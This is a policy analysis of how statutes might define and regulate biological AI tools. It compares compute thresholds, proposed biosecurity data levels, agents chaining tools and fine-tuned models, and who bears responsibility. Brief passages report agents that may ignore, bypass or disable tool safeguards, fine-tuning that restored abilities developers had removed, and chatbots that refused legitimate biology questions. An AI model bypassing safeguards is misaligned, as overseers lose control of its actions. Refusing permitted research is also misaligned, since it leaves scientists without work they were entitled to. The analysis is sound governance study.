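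Galactica and the agent are the boundary cases. A search organised around biological tasks could easily overlook a model that reads scientific papers and can also produce some sequences. Chan and colleagues argue that protein design may rate as a moderate concern in isolation but a greater one if the user can also order DNA or have a machine carry out the experiments. A score for a single tool can't account for every combination in which people might use it.

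Categories work better for organising a search than for setting the scope of a law. If a statute covered only tools in the eight categories, a developer could argue that its model belonged to none of them, and a new kind of tool would be exempt until someone added a ninth category. If the statute covered any model with a listed capability, the model's category would not affect whether the law applied. CAISI could still use the categories to decide where to look first, and update them as the field changed.

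## Classifying training data by hazard

A list of dangerous capabilities is useful only if someone finds out which models have them, and the tests are difficult and sometimes dangerous. In the same testimony to Congress, Pannu also proposed acting before a model is trained. Governments would control access to a small class of data that links the genetic sequences of pathogens to dangerous properties, such as how easily a virus spreads. All other biological data would stay open. Developers without the restricted data should find it much harder to train a model with the matching capability, whatever the model's size or stated purpose.

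Pannu called this class a "narrow band" and gave the example of comprehensive "genotype-to-phenotype mappings for pandemic pathogens". A genotype is an organism's genetic sequence and a phenotype is its observable traits, so a mapping records what many versions of a gene do.

*Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) traces the proposal to a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of genetic engineering, where more than 100 researchers endorsed data controls to keep AI from helping to make biological weapons. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) then set out five "biosecurity data levels" (BDLs). A shorter version of the paper appeared in *Science* in February 2026, according to the commentary *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026).

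### The five levels

Bloomfield and colleagues place data according to what an AI model could learn from it, and the controls become stricter at each level.

| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Examples | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | The vast majority of biological data | Open |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and other organisms whose cells have a nucleus) | Viral genomes, protein sequences and structures | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
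| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics change hosts, survive in the environment or escape detection | Sequences labelled with functions, laboratory measurements | Users with accredited identities |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, and evade immunity or treatment | The same kinds of data, plus results from animal studies | Approved uses, in a secure computing environment |
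| BDL-4 | What makes variants of potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural strains | The same kinds of data, for those virus families | Pre-screening and the closest monitoring |

The names imitate the biosafety levels of laboratories, but the two scales are otherwise unrelated.

The levels apply to datasets rather than models, but the test models' training data can be sorted into them as if scientists had just produced it.

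| Test model | Likely level of its most sensitive training data |
|---|---|
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | BDL-1, or higher if its keywords for protein function count as functional labels |
| ESM3-open | BDL-0, because its developers removed viral sequences |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Probably BDL-1, if its proteins include viral ones |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | BDL-0, because its developers removed viruses that infect eukaryotes |
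| Galactica-120B | Unclear, since the levels don't mention scientific text |
| AlphaFold 2 | BDL-1, because the known protein structures include viral ones |
| Small fine-tuned predictor | BDL-2 to BDL-4, if it learned measured properties of viruses |
| General language-model agent | Unclear, for the same reason as Galactica |

Ranking models by the hazard of their training data almost reverses the ranking by compute. The small predictor, which compute thresholds and tests of generality miss, was trained on the most sensitive data, while Evo 2 was trained on some of the least sensitive. Developers also couldn't get around this classification by mixing in ordinary text, because the pathogen data would keep its hazard level. They could get around the 2023 order's test of "primarily biological sequence data" that way.

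A regulator could use the levels to decide which models need attention. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* describes a separate framework, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, that sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels. Its example of a high-risk tool is a model trained on high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with functional data.

The wording would need revision before it could go into a statute. All four restricted levels concern viruses, so data on bacteria and toxins would stay in BDL-0. That fits the priority Pannu and colleagues gave to agents that could cause a pandemic, but it leaves out much of what governments already regulate. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026), a memo from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, proposes also controlling sequences from "select agents", the pathogens and toxins on the US government's list.

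BDL-1, by contrast, is very broad. It would include the genome of a virus that infects only tomatoes. It also includes structures that a program has predicted from a sequence, so a botanist who ran AlphaFold 2 on one of that virus's proteins would create BDL-1 data.

Bloomfield and colleagues consider earlier research policies too vague because they ask scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". Yet their own levels use the same phrase, covering data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They acknowledge that the definitions are preliminary and want officials to specify virus families, types of data and quantities. A minimum quantity would exempt small studies, but it would also give laboratories a reason to split a large dataset into several small ones.

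### Who would classify the data

Pannu asked Congress to have the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy formalise a framework. Bloomfield and colleagues, who include Pannu, prefer an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. Congress would create the board, which would write the classification rules and revise them regularly.

Lead researchers would classify their data before collecting it, ideally with a simple tool from the board. An institutional or regional committee would check each classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would review the most concerning types of experiment itself. Researchers could appeal to an independent body.

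The paper argues for a neutral board because the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs much of the existing oversight, is also the world's largest funder of basic research. The rules would also bind privately funded scientists, unlike the 2026 US policies on experiments and DNA orders. If Congress didn't act, the NIH could issue a first version of the rules, but that version would probably reach only the institutions the NIH funds.

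A board seems the better choice for permanent rules, since a White House office's priorities can change with each president. Classifying data before collecting it will sometimes fail, because part of BDL-4 covers variants "demonstrated to enhance" a dangerous trait, and a laboratory can't know whether it has any until it has done the experiment. The rules would need a quick way to raise a dataset's level during a project.

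### The comparison with private health data

Scientists already accept limits on access to medical records and human genomes. Judd describes the two tiers of access in the NIH's All of Us programme, which has more than 750,000 participants. Researchers can see aggregate data after agreeing to terms online. To see data on individuals, they must belong to a verified institution, complete ethics training and have a signed agreement. They must also work on the programme's own computers and can't download the data.

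A system like this is called a trusted research environment. Researchers send their code to the data, and only checked results leave. England's OpenSAFELY does this with health records, and Bloomfield and colleagues would require such environments for BDL-3 and BDL-4 data. Controlled access doesn't have to stop research. Judd notes that scientists have published more than 18,000 papers using UK Biobank, which holds linked health and genetic data on 500,000 people under a single access system.

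The comparison with health data has limits. A hospital can remove names from its records and keep most of their scientific value, but in a dataset on how a virus spreads, the sensitive information is usually what makes it useful. The results are also harder to review. A reviewer can read the table of averages that a health researcher typically wants to take away, but nobody can tell what the trained model an AI developer wants to take away has learned by looking at its weights.

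For this reason, Bloomfield and colleagues would bar developers from exporting the raw weights of models trained on highly hazardous data. The data rule would therefore also restrict models, since nobody could release such a model with open weights. It would also require a lot of computing power inside the secure environment. Existing health systems haven't had to support large AI training runs, so they want Congress to pay for a shared platform, with user fees covering some of the running costs.

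NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and scientists have complained that some decisions seem arbitrary and are hard to appeal. In response, the proposal guarantees deadlines and appeals.

### What Evo 2 and ESM3-open left out

Some developers have already restricted their training data, as the Evo 2 and ESM3-open teams did by excluding viral sequences. Bloomfield and colleagues report that ESM3 did noticeably worse on virus-related benchmarks without the viral proteins, and that the exclusion left Evo 2 poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viruses that infect people.

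These were voluntary decisions. Pannu told Axios, in *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), that developers had to make their "best guess" because no expert body had said which data was risky.

Open weights let other people undo such an exclusion through fine-tuning, and some of the researchers behind the levels tested this with Evo 2. The fine-tuned model did better than the released version on two prediction tests involving human viruses. The tests don't show that the model could design a working virus. They also compared it only with the released version, so they don't show how much of the lost ability fine-tuning restored.

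Leaving data out of training is therefore a weak safeguard if anyone can download it elsewhere. Controlling access to the data would strengthen the safeguard. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that it could even make open release safer, because people who downloaded a model would struggle to get the data needed to alter it. This is a good argument for controlling data that isn't public yet, but it doesn't help much with Evo 2, because the genomes left out of its training data are mostly in public databases.

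The experiments also support the lowest restricted level better than the higher ones, because all the experiments involved viral sequences, which by themselves are BDL-1 data. The case for stricter controls on functional data depends on the assumption that cells and organisms are too complicated for a model to predict traits such as transmissibility from sequences alone.

Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict viral fitness (roughly, how well a virus reproduces) from sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, restricting functional data will achieve little, and governments would have to consider restricting sequences much more tightly, which would hinder ordinary research far more. The paper calls for experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect. Those experiments should come before any law that fixes the levels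 in detail.

### The data bills in Congress

Congress has so far been more interested in making biological data easier to use. In 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which advises Congress, recommended that the Department of Energy build a "Web of Biological Data", a single point of access to federally funded datasets. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, the relevant part of its report, calls for safeguards "proportionate to the sensitivity of the data".

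Pannu cited the commission as supporting controls on data that could enable misuse of AI, but the commission's discussion of data security is much less specific. Its full report (NSCEB, 2026) distinguishes molecular from functional data, human from non-human data, and human health data from other information about people. The list has no separate category for pathogens, though the commission says it isn't exhaustive. The report's examples of sensitive non-human data are commercial, such as farm yields and manufacturing conditions. The commission also wants to keep China from obtaining bulk and sensitive US data.

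Two bills from 2026 follow its recommendations. Todd Young and Ben Ray Luján introduced one of them, the *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act*, in the US Senate in March. It would have NIST, the federal standards agency, set standards so that AI developers can train models on data from certain federally funded research. The bill defines biological data as information "derived from the structure, function, or process of a biological system". This covers measurements of a dangerous virus and of a yeast enzyme's heat tolerance, and the bill does not distinguish between them.

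The bill requires cybersecurity frameworks for agencies and researchers, but it has no hazard categories or access tiers. NIST's director could declare that a dataset isn't "artificial intelligence-ready" even if it meets the definition, and could in theory use this power to keep a hazardous dataset out of the programme. But the bill gives no grounds for such a decision, and the decision wouldn't restrict who could see the data.

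The US Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* would require the Web to have "tiered levels of cybersecurity safeguards and access controls". Senator Young introduced the bill as S. 4770 on June 11, the same day as the House version, H.R. 9307. A national laboratory would test a first version of the Web within two years and expand it within five, for up to $500 million in total. The expanded version would have to match its safeguards to the sensitivity of the data "to prevent misuse".

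The bill doesn't define biological data or misuse, and it doesn't specify how many tiers there should be or what belongs in each. Its one clear restriction is based on the user's country. The Web must limit access for adversarial countries and for those that don't share their own data in return. NSCEB's announcement of the bill, *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), quotes the bill's sponsors on privacy and on exploitation by the Chinese Communist Party, but they don't mention pathogens.

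The laboratory running the Web could probably adopt the biosecurity data levels without another law. But it might not, because the bill guarantees only one biosecurity expert on the 12-member advisory board, compared with four industry representatives. The levels would apply only to data that the Web hosts or connects to. If a linked database also had its own open website, a user could get the data there instead.

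Judd suggests that NIST develop standard labels that describe the privacy, commercial and biosecurity risks of biological data. Adding these labels to the AI-Ready bill would be a modest change. Without them, the bill could make hazardous datasets easier to train on, along with all the others.

### Published data, combined data and outbreaks

The US government considered restricting pathogen data once before, after the anthrax letters of 2001. The National Research Council's *Seeking Security* (2004) advised against it. Complete genomes of more than 100 disease-causing microbes were already freely available online, and copies might exist in hundreds of places around the world. The committee also tried sorting genome data by risk and found the categories weren't much help, partly because people can learn about dangerous organisms from data on their harmless relatives. It even rejected simply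 requiring users to register, because that wouldn't stop a determined person.

Bloomfield and colleagues avoid part of this problem by applying their rules only to newly created data. Restricting old data would inconvenience honest researchers while others kept using existing copies. Much of the most relevant data may not exist yet, either. The commentary *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026) says a National Academies report found that well-curated biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas, such as protein sequences and structures.

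The 2004 committee's reasoning also applies less well to functional data. The committee argued that a pathogen's genome doesn't show which changes would make the pathogen more dangerous, and that finding out takes substantial and sophisticated work. Functional data records the results of that kind of work. But the committee's objection to registration is still a strong argument against BDL-1, which covers ordinary viral genomes and relies mainly on tracking who downloads them. Pannu's own "narrow band" seems closer to BDL-3 and BDL-4, and a legislature could reasonably start with those two.

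A rule for new data works slowly. Suppose the amount of some type of data doubles every two years. The share under control *t* years after the rule begins is

1 − 2^(−t/2)

which is zero on the first day, half after two years and three quarters after four. The older data also stays useful for training.

"Newly created" needs its own definition. If a scientist predicts a protein's structure today from a viral sequence published in 2010, the structure is new, but restricting it would achieve almost nothing because anyone with the same program could reproduce it.

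A scheme that classifies each dataset separately would miss hazards that arise only when datasets are combined. Suppose one laboratory publishes the sequences of 500 numbered yeast enzymes, and another publishes the heat tolerance of the same 500 enzymes under the same numbers. Neither file links sequence to function, but together they make a training set that does. Judd warns that combining low-risk records could similarly reveal characteristics of a pathogen that no single database would.

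Judd proposes monitoring how researchers use data across databases and flagging unusual patterns. That could work inside a managed system, but BDL-0 data is open, so people could combine it on their own computers without being observed. A rule could treat the combined file as a new dataset with its own level, which would at least bind researchers who follow the rules.

Controls could also slow work on vaccines and disease surveillance. Newly collected influenza virus genomes would be BDL-1 data, and laboratories tracking an outbreak need to share them quickly and in bulk. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a significant, ongoing outbreak.

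*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a commentary, considers how this exemption would have worked in early 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Vaccine developers were using the results before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work might have counted as BDL-3 or BDL-4, and a panel would have had to decide whether to release it when no one yet knew how serious the outbreak was. The commentary supports the levels overall but calls for an exemption that doesn't depend on a panel's deliberations.

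One solution would be to lift the restrictions automatically when a health agency reports a new human outbreak, and let the board restore them later. But anything laboratories published while the restrictions were lifted would stay public, so the viruses that had caused pandemics could end up among those with the most open data.

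## Agents, combined tools and fine-tuned models

The biosecurity data levels classify one dataset at a time, and most of the other definitions classify one model at a time. But people increasingly use biological AI tools together. A scientist can describe a goal in plain English to an agent, which plans the work and runs other programs to do it. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) describes a commercial product of this kind, whose coordinating agent has more than 60 skills and connectors for fields such as genomics.

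Agents, combined tools and fine-tuned models make it harder to decide what to regulate. An agent can supply the skill needed to use a specialised tool. A scientist can link several narrow tools that each fall below any threshold. A small laboratory can fine-tune a public model into a new one at little cost.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced AI models, published a brief on agents and biological tools in July 2026. The brief focuses on tools that contribute to biological design, engineering, optimisation or experimental planning, or that help create further tools. It mostly leaves out defensive and analytic tools, such as programs for quality control.

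The brief divides the risks into two classes. Agents may lower barriers to entry, so people with less training can do what experts already do, and may raise the ceiling of harm by helping skilled people do things that were impractical before. Sandbrink associated chatbots mainly with helping novices and design tools mainly with extending experts' abilities, but an agent that runs design tools could do both. The Forum bases its case on conversations with experts and on other groups' studies, and it mostly describes what agents "may" do.

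### Agents that can run the tools

A person using a typical biological tool has to choose it, install it, format the input correctly and interpret the output. Halstead thought novices were unlikely to manage this. Several studies from 2026 tested whether agents can do these steps for them.

Lee and colleagues first quizzed seven agents on which tool suits which job. Many agents scored about 80% when a question named a function, such as designing a protein, but all did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents then had to navigate the code of two tools and carry out simple tasks. They often succeeded, but most were inconsistent, and many failures came from mishandling data or trouble working without supervision. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help, so even an expert might struggle to predict what an agent needs to be told.

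*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), a benchmark for protein design, found that leading language models can lower barriers by looking up information, identifying suitable tools and running them directly.

The strongest laboratory evidence comes from Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026). Two of the company's models designed small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins, many of them standard benchmarks in drug research. The models ran publicly available design and structure-prediction programs and chose which ones to combine themselves. Two outside companies made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound to their targets, and the models succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets. Success rates ranged from 22.6% to 35.1%, depending on the model and the set-up, compared with a typical 10–15% in the field.

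The agents' instructions ran to about 30,000 tokens, the length of a short book, and contained detailed guidance on protein design. The study therefore shows that an agent can carry out an expert's plan without further guidance. It does not show that a novice could get the same result from a one-line request. But Anthropic published the instructions, so other people can reuse them, and none of the definitions of a biological AI tool covers a text file containing expert guidance.

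The agents also used a lot of computing power. In one set-up, an agent working on many targets at once could spend up to 12,500 hours of time on NVIDIA's H100 chips running the specialised programs. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second, so the upper limit was

12,500 × 3,600 × 10^15 = 4.5 × 10^22 operations

or about 17 times the training compute of ESM3-open. The real figure was probably much lower, because chips rarely run at full speed. Either way, none of it counts towards a threshold for training compute, because the agents were running finished models.

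### Chains of narrow tools

A chain can do much more than any of its parts. Suppose a generator proposes 10,000 variants of a yeast enzyme, and 1% of them tolerate heat. A laboratory that can test only 100 would expect to find one good enzyme. Now add a predictor that accepts half of the good variants and 2% of the bad ones. It passes

(100 × 0.5) + (9,900 × 0.02) = 50 + 198 = 248 variants

of which about 20% are good, so the same 100 tests would find about 20. A second predictor with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the share to about 86%. Real predictors often learn from similar data and make the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

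Even if the trait were dangerous, a regulator who examined these tools separately would find little to worry about, because the generator is nearly always wrong and the predictors don't design anything. The predictors account for nearly all the improvement, but they might count as analytic tools that the Forum sets aside. The Forum recommends testing agents and tools together, which would avoid this mistake. But its way of choosing relevant tools would be risky in a statute, because a tool's importance can depend on what someone connects it to.

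Adding up the training compute of every tool in a chain wouldn't help much. RFdiffusion, the protein-design program in Rivera's comparison, took 2.14 × 10^20 FLOP to train. A chain would need

10^23 ÷ (2.14 × 10^20) ≈ 467

programs of that size to reach the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models. If the sum included the agent's own language model, the result would be the opposite. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP would put every chain over the threshold, including one that sorts yeast enzymes.

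Regulators couldn't test every chain either. The 57 tools that the Global Risk Index assessed in detail could form 57 × 56 × 55 = 175,560 three-step sequences. Most wouldn't work, because one tool's output wouldn't fit the next tool's input, but the number still rises quickly as developers release more tools. A more practical test would be to give an agent a standard set of tools and a safe task, then measure what it achieves. The result would be out of date once someone added a better tool to the set.

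Hopkins argued that biological models are general enough for the EU AI Act to cover because they can be chained with other tools. The argument is stronger for a broad model such as ESM3 than for a single-function predictor, since a narrow tool doesn't become general just because something else can use its output.

### Fine-tuned models

Developers made about one in five of the models in Epoch AI's survey (253 of 1,196) by fine-tuning an existing model. The most common base was ESM-2, a family of protein language models from Meta, used for 58 of them. ProtBERT was used for 15, and AlphaFold 2 and ProtGPT2 for seven each.

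Fine-tuning is cheap because the base model has already learned general patterns in proteins or DNA. The small pathogen predictor among the test models needed about 4 × 10^17 FLOP on top of its base model. One H100 running at 40% of its top speed could do that in

(4 × 10^17) ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 1,000 seconds

or about 17 minutes. Collecting good data and checking the results would take far longer, so a rule based on computing would measure the easiest part of the work.

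The EU's rule for modified models, which normally applies only above a third of the original training compute, has this problem. When the number of parameters stays the same, the fraction is simply the number of new tokens divided by the number of original ones. If a laboratory fine-tunes on 100 million tokens, and the base model processed a trillion, the result is

10^8 ÷ 10^12 = 0.01%

The rule wouldn't apply to most of these models, because a protein model such as ESM-2 almost certainly isn't general-purpose under the guidelines. Even if a company passed the one-third threshold, the European Commission would ask it to document only its own changes and new training data.

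A law could instead count the base model's compute as part of each fine-tuned model's total. Every model fine-tuned from the same version of ESM-2 would then have nearly the same total, whether it predicted an enzyme's function or a pathogen's properties. The biosecurity data levels would separate these models much better, because the models differ in the data their developers added.

Regulators could also focus on the base model. A developer could fine-tune it before release on sensitive but safely held data, to see what others might turn it into. This is reasonable for a large new model, but it comes too late for ESM-2, whose weights are already public. It would also be unfair to hold Meta responsible for 58 later projects that it didn't choose and may not know about.

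Epoch AI's database records which model each developer fine-tuned and, separately, which models an agent runs. A public register could do the same. If someone later found a dangerous ability in a base model, officials could use the fine-tuning records to find the models built from it. Records of what an agent runs would be less reliable, because an agent may choose different tools for every request.

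Agents could also make fine-tuning easier. The Frontier Model Forum expects that non-experts may use agents to adapt tools for narrow tasks, and that agents may help users restore abilities that developers removed by filtering the training data. If so, far more people would be able to make new biological models than there are laboratories publishing them.

### Language models sold for biology

Some companies now sell language models specifically for life-science research. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents a "purpose-built" model for biology and drug discovery that answers in ordinary language, plans experiments and operates scientific tools. It can also do work previously done by specialised models. In one test, it predicted the properties of unpublished RNA sequences and generated new sequences. The best of its ten submissions ranked above the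 95th percentile of human experts at prediction and around the 84th percentile at generation.

OpenAI ran that test in Codex, its app for coding agents, where a model can write and run its own programs. The score therefore measures the model and its software together, and doesn't show how much biological knowledge is in the model's weights.

GPT-Rosalind probably fits some existing definitions of a biological AI tool and not others. Halstead's definition probably covers it, because OpenAI developed it to support biological research, though the definition also requires training on biological data. A definition limited to models trained "primarily" on biological data probably excludes it, because a model needs a lot of ordinary text to converse and reason in English. In the EU, it would count as a general-purpose model if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, because it produces language.

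The generality condition in California's SB 53 is harder to apply, because OpenAI could argue that it designed the model for biology. That argument would be weak, since the model can write about anything, but the marketing supports it. The biology branch of S. 5616 would have avoided the dispute for any model above the bill's compute threshold.

Drafters could close this gap by covering any model made from a covered model, whatever its intended purpose. That would treat GPT-Rosalind like the general model behind it without a separate definition of a biological chatbot.

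### Who would be responsible

A single request can involve several organisations. Suppose a university publishes a protein-design model, a second organisation packages it for agents, a third runs the agent, and an employee of a drug company types the request. The example is realistic, since NVIDIA offers biological models to Anthropic's agent as "skills", each with information about its purpose and required inputs. In a policy brief for the Canadian research institute Mila, Nugteren raises the question of who has to manage the risks in such arrangements.

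The university knows its model best and can test it before release. But it can't foresee every combination, and it loses control once the weights are public. Agents may also ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into the tool, as experiments cited by the Frontier Model Forum suggest.

The agent's developer is in a better position if it also hosts the agent, because it can see the request, the tools the agent runs and the results. There are few such companies, and they already have safety staff. The Forum accepts that its members can monitor how agents use biological tools, but says they can't monitor the wider ecosystem, and concludes that "no single entity" can manage the risks. That is true, but it is also convenient for an industry body, and it shouldn't excuse a company from monitoring its own agents.

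A scientist who writes a script linking three tools is the obvious person to hold responsible, but responsibility is less clear when an agent links them. In Anthropic's protein study, people set the goal and the models chose the programs, so no person chose the combination. The law could hold the user responsible for the goal and the agent's developer responsible for taking reasonable precautions, roughly as it treats an employer and the maker of a machine.

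The laboratory that chose the new data for a fine-tuned model should be responsible for that model. A cloud company or website that hosts the weights is easy to find and can shut off access, but it usually knows little about what the model does. Requiring hosts to act on a warning makes more sense than expecting them to assess every model.

EU law already divides some of these roles. According to AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents*, a model developer's compliance doesn't cover agents that other businesses build on the model. A business that launches an agent under its own brand may count as the agent's "provider", while one that only uses the agent in its work is normally a "deployer". These labels have limited effect for biology, because most of the stricter duties for systems depend on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which doesn't include biological design.

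### Model, system, service or user

A law can regulate a model, the complete system built around it, the service that provides access to it, or the people who use it. The table shows how each choice would apply to four cases.

| Case | Rule for models | Rule for systems | Rule for services | Rule for users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted agent runs a public protein tool | Covers the language model, but often not the tool | Covers the combination | Covers the request and the use of the tool | Works if the host checks who its users are |
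| An open-weights agent runs the same tool on a private computer | Applies only when the developer releases the agent's model | Hard to apply, since nobody supplied the combination | No service to regulate | Works only if the law binds the user directly |
| A scientist's script links three small tools | Each tool may be below the threshold | Applies if the scientist supplies the script to others | Applies only to tools that run on someone else's computers | Works only if the law binds the scientist directly |
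| A laboratory fine-tunes a public model and posts the weights | Applies if the rule considers data or capability | Weights alone may not count as a system | Covers the site that hosts the weights | Can't control who downloads them |

Regulating whole systems fits the science best. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 specialists. Participants stressed the need to assess risk in real-world systems rather than in any single model. They noted that linked tools make evaluation harder, and that responsibility is scattered across agencies, jurisdictions and companies.

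It is hard to define what counts as part of a system. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, argues that the EU AI Act assumes a mostly linear chain from model to system to deployer, while many products now combine several models and services. An agent with internet access can also install a program its developer has never heard of, so a system could gain a new tool soon after a regulator approves it.

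The EU has chosen not to define agents separately. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that legislators wrote a functional definition of an AI system so that they wouldn't have to keep updating it as designs changed. The European Commission describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, but in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* it considers its existing definitions of systems and general-purpose models enough to cover them. It adds that a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive when it designates a model as having systemic risk. The Commission could therefore treat an agent's ability to run biological tools as a reason for stricter duties, even though the tools are outside the Act.

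Service rules have the advantage of applying while someone is using the tools. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies monitor agents differently from chatbots, because signs of misuse may be spread across code, data access and many separate steps. But a company can't see the whole pattern if a user does each step with a different provider.

A strict service can also block an honest scientist without stopping anyone willing to download a different model. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a small test in which a researcher asked several models about a laboratory method for removing human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weights models answered, and a molecular biologist rated the best open answers above the one from Opus 5. The test used only one question, so it can't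 establish how often services refuse legitimate requests.

Lee and colleagues found that closed models frequently refused or blocked questions involving riskier tasks. This is better evidence that service controls have some effect, although the study was not designed to measure how many harmless requests they also blocked.

Checking users can reduce needless refusals, since developers can give vetted laboratories access to abilities they withhold from the public. In August 2026, Anthropic was blocking protein design for general users of Claude Fable 5 while it prepared an access programme for scientists. OpenAI already limits GPT-Rosalind to approved users at organisations that do legitimate research and have controls against misuse. Buying a subscription isn't enough, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. The company began with businesses in the United States and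 opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide in September. In October, it added a plan for academic laboratories, described in *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs*.

OpenAI vets users of GPT-Rosalind, but any user can install its free plug-in, which connects the company's ordinary models to more than 50 scientific databases and tools. Those models have their own safeguards, and most of the databases were already public, so the plug-in isn't necessarily a mistake. But a rule for users of "biological AI models" could require checks on everyone who uses GPT-Rosalind while exempting people who connect an ordinary chatbot to the same tools.

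## What each definition misses and what it sweeps in

The table below applies six definitions to the eight test models. It leaves aside exemptions and the developer's location, and assumes that the agent runs on a chatbot trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. "Unclear" means that lawyers could reasonably disagree or that someone would have to assess the model first.

| Test model | 2023 US order | S. 5616 and California's SB 53 | S. 5616 without its compute condition | EU test for general-purpose models | Has a listed dangerous capability | Trained on data at BDL-2 or above |
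|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, 98 billion parameters | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| ESM3-open | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered |
| Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear | Not covered |
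| Galactica-120B | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |
| AlphaFold 2 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Unclear | Not covered |
| Small fine-tuned predictor | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | Unclear | Covered |
| General language-model agent | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered | Unclear | Unclear |

The last two columns are hypothetical. Congress hasn't adopted the list of capabilities that Pannu asked for, and the biosecurity data levels (BDLs) were written for datasets. The final column shows what would happen if a law applied to any model trained on functional data about dangerous viruses, a category of data that starts at BDL-2.

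The 2023 order and the data test don't clearly cover any of the same tools, of those compared here. The order covered the largest sequence models, while the data test covers the small predictor. If the danger comes mainly from scale, the order was roughly right, but if it comes mainly from specialised data, the order covered almost entirely the wrong models. Every definition already written into a law, bill or order covers the agent, probably because most drafters were thinking about chatbots.

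The column for capabilities has no firm answers at all, although it comes closest to what worries people.

### Counting the errors

Eight hand-picked models can't show how often a definition goes wrong, especially as nobody has published a risk rating for each of them. RAND did rate the 57 tools shortlisted for the Global Risk Index. It rated 13 Red and 15 Amber, and the other 29 needed no immediate action.

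A rule covering all 57 tools would include every Red tool and 44 others, about 3.4 for each Red one. If the Amber tools also deserve some attention, the number covered needlessly falls to 29, about half of the total.

A rule with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would miss all 57 tools, including the 13 Red ones. Outsiders can't look up each tool's compute because, as Manlangit and colleagues note, the index doesn't name its finalists. But the highest figures that Epoch AI collected for biological models are around 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold. The effect of a 10^23 threshold is harder to determine. Few biological models had passed it when the team did its work, so it would probably have covered a handful of the 57 at most, and outsiders can't tell whether any of those were Red without the names.

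Whether 44 extra tools are too many depends on what the rule requires. Let *B* be the benefit of dealing with one Red tool, and *C* the burden on each developer the rule covers. Covering all 57 is worthwhile if

13*B* > 57*C*, or *B* > 4.4*C*

A one-page notice would easily pass that test, but a long delay before release might not, because it would also hold back 44 tools that scientists could use to develop vaccines and drugs.

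The Red share, about 23%, shouldn't be applied to all 1,131 tools that the project found, because the 57 tools behind it weren't a random sample. They were what Zakaria calls a "minimal set" of frontier tools, so extending their results to the whole field would probably overstate the number of Red tools.

The index shows only that between 13 and 1,087 of the 1,131 tools would be rated Red. If none of the unassessed tools were Red, a rule covering all 1,131 would also cover 1,118 tools that aren't Red, or 86 for each Red one. If the share of Red tools were the same as among the finalists, the ratio would again be 3.4. The unassessed tools are mostly less advanced, so the true ratio is probably well above 3.4, but nobody knows by how much.

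Before voting on a broad rule, a legislature should have an estimate of how many unassessed tools are Red, which a random sample could provide with relatively little work. If reviewers rated 200 of the 1,074 unassessed tools and found no Red ones, they could be about 95% confident that the Red share was below 3/200, or 1.5%, which is no more than about 16 tools.

### Loopholes and accidental gaps

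In *Report launch*, a 2023 announcement from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, Nelson and Rose explained that they had sorted biological AI tools into subcategories to help governments target their rules "without stifling innovation". According to Qureshi and colleagues, the report it announced also warned that developers might deliberately exploit loopholes if oversight covered too narrow a range of models. These positions are compatible because a government can impose strict duties on a few tools while keeping the power to look at many more.

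Nobody appears to have documented a case of a developer changing a biological model to avoid one of these definitions. Warnings such as the one in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* describe what developers could do.

The lack of cases of avoidance isn't very reassuring, because developers have had little to avoid. The 2023 order lasted less than 15 months and required only reports, and the later US state laws set thresholds that no specialised biological model comes near. Avoidance would also be hard to recognise, since a laboratory that stops training at 9 × 10^22 FLOP could have done so either to avoid a threshold of 10^23 or because it ran out of money.

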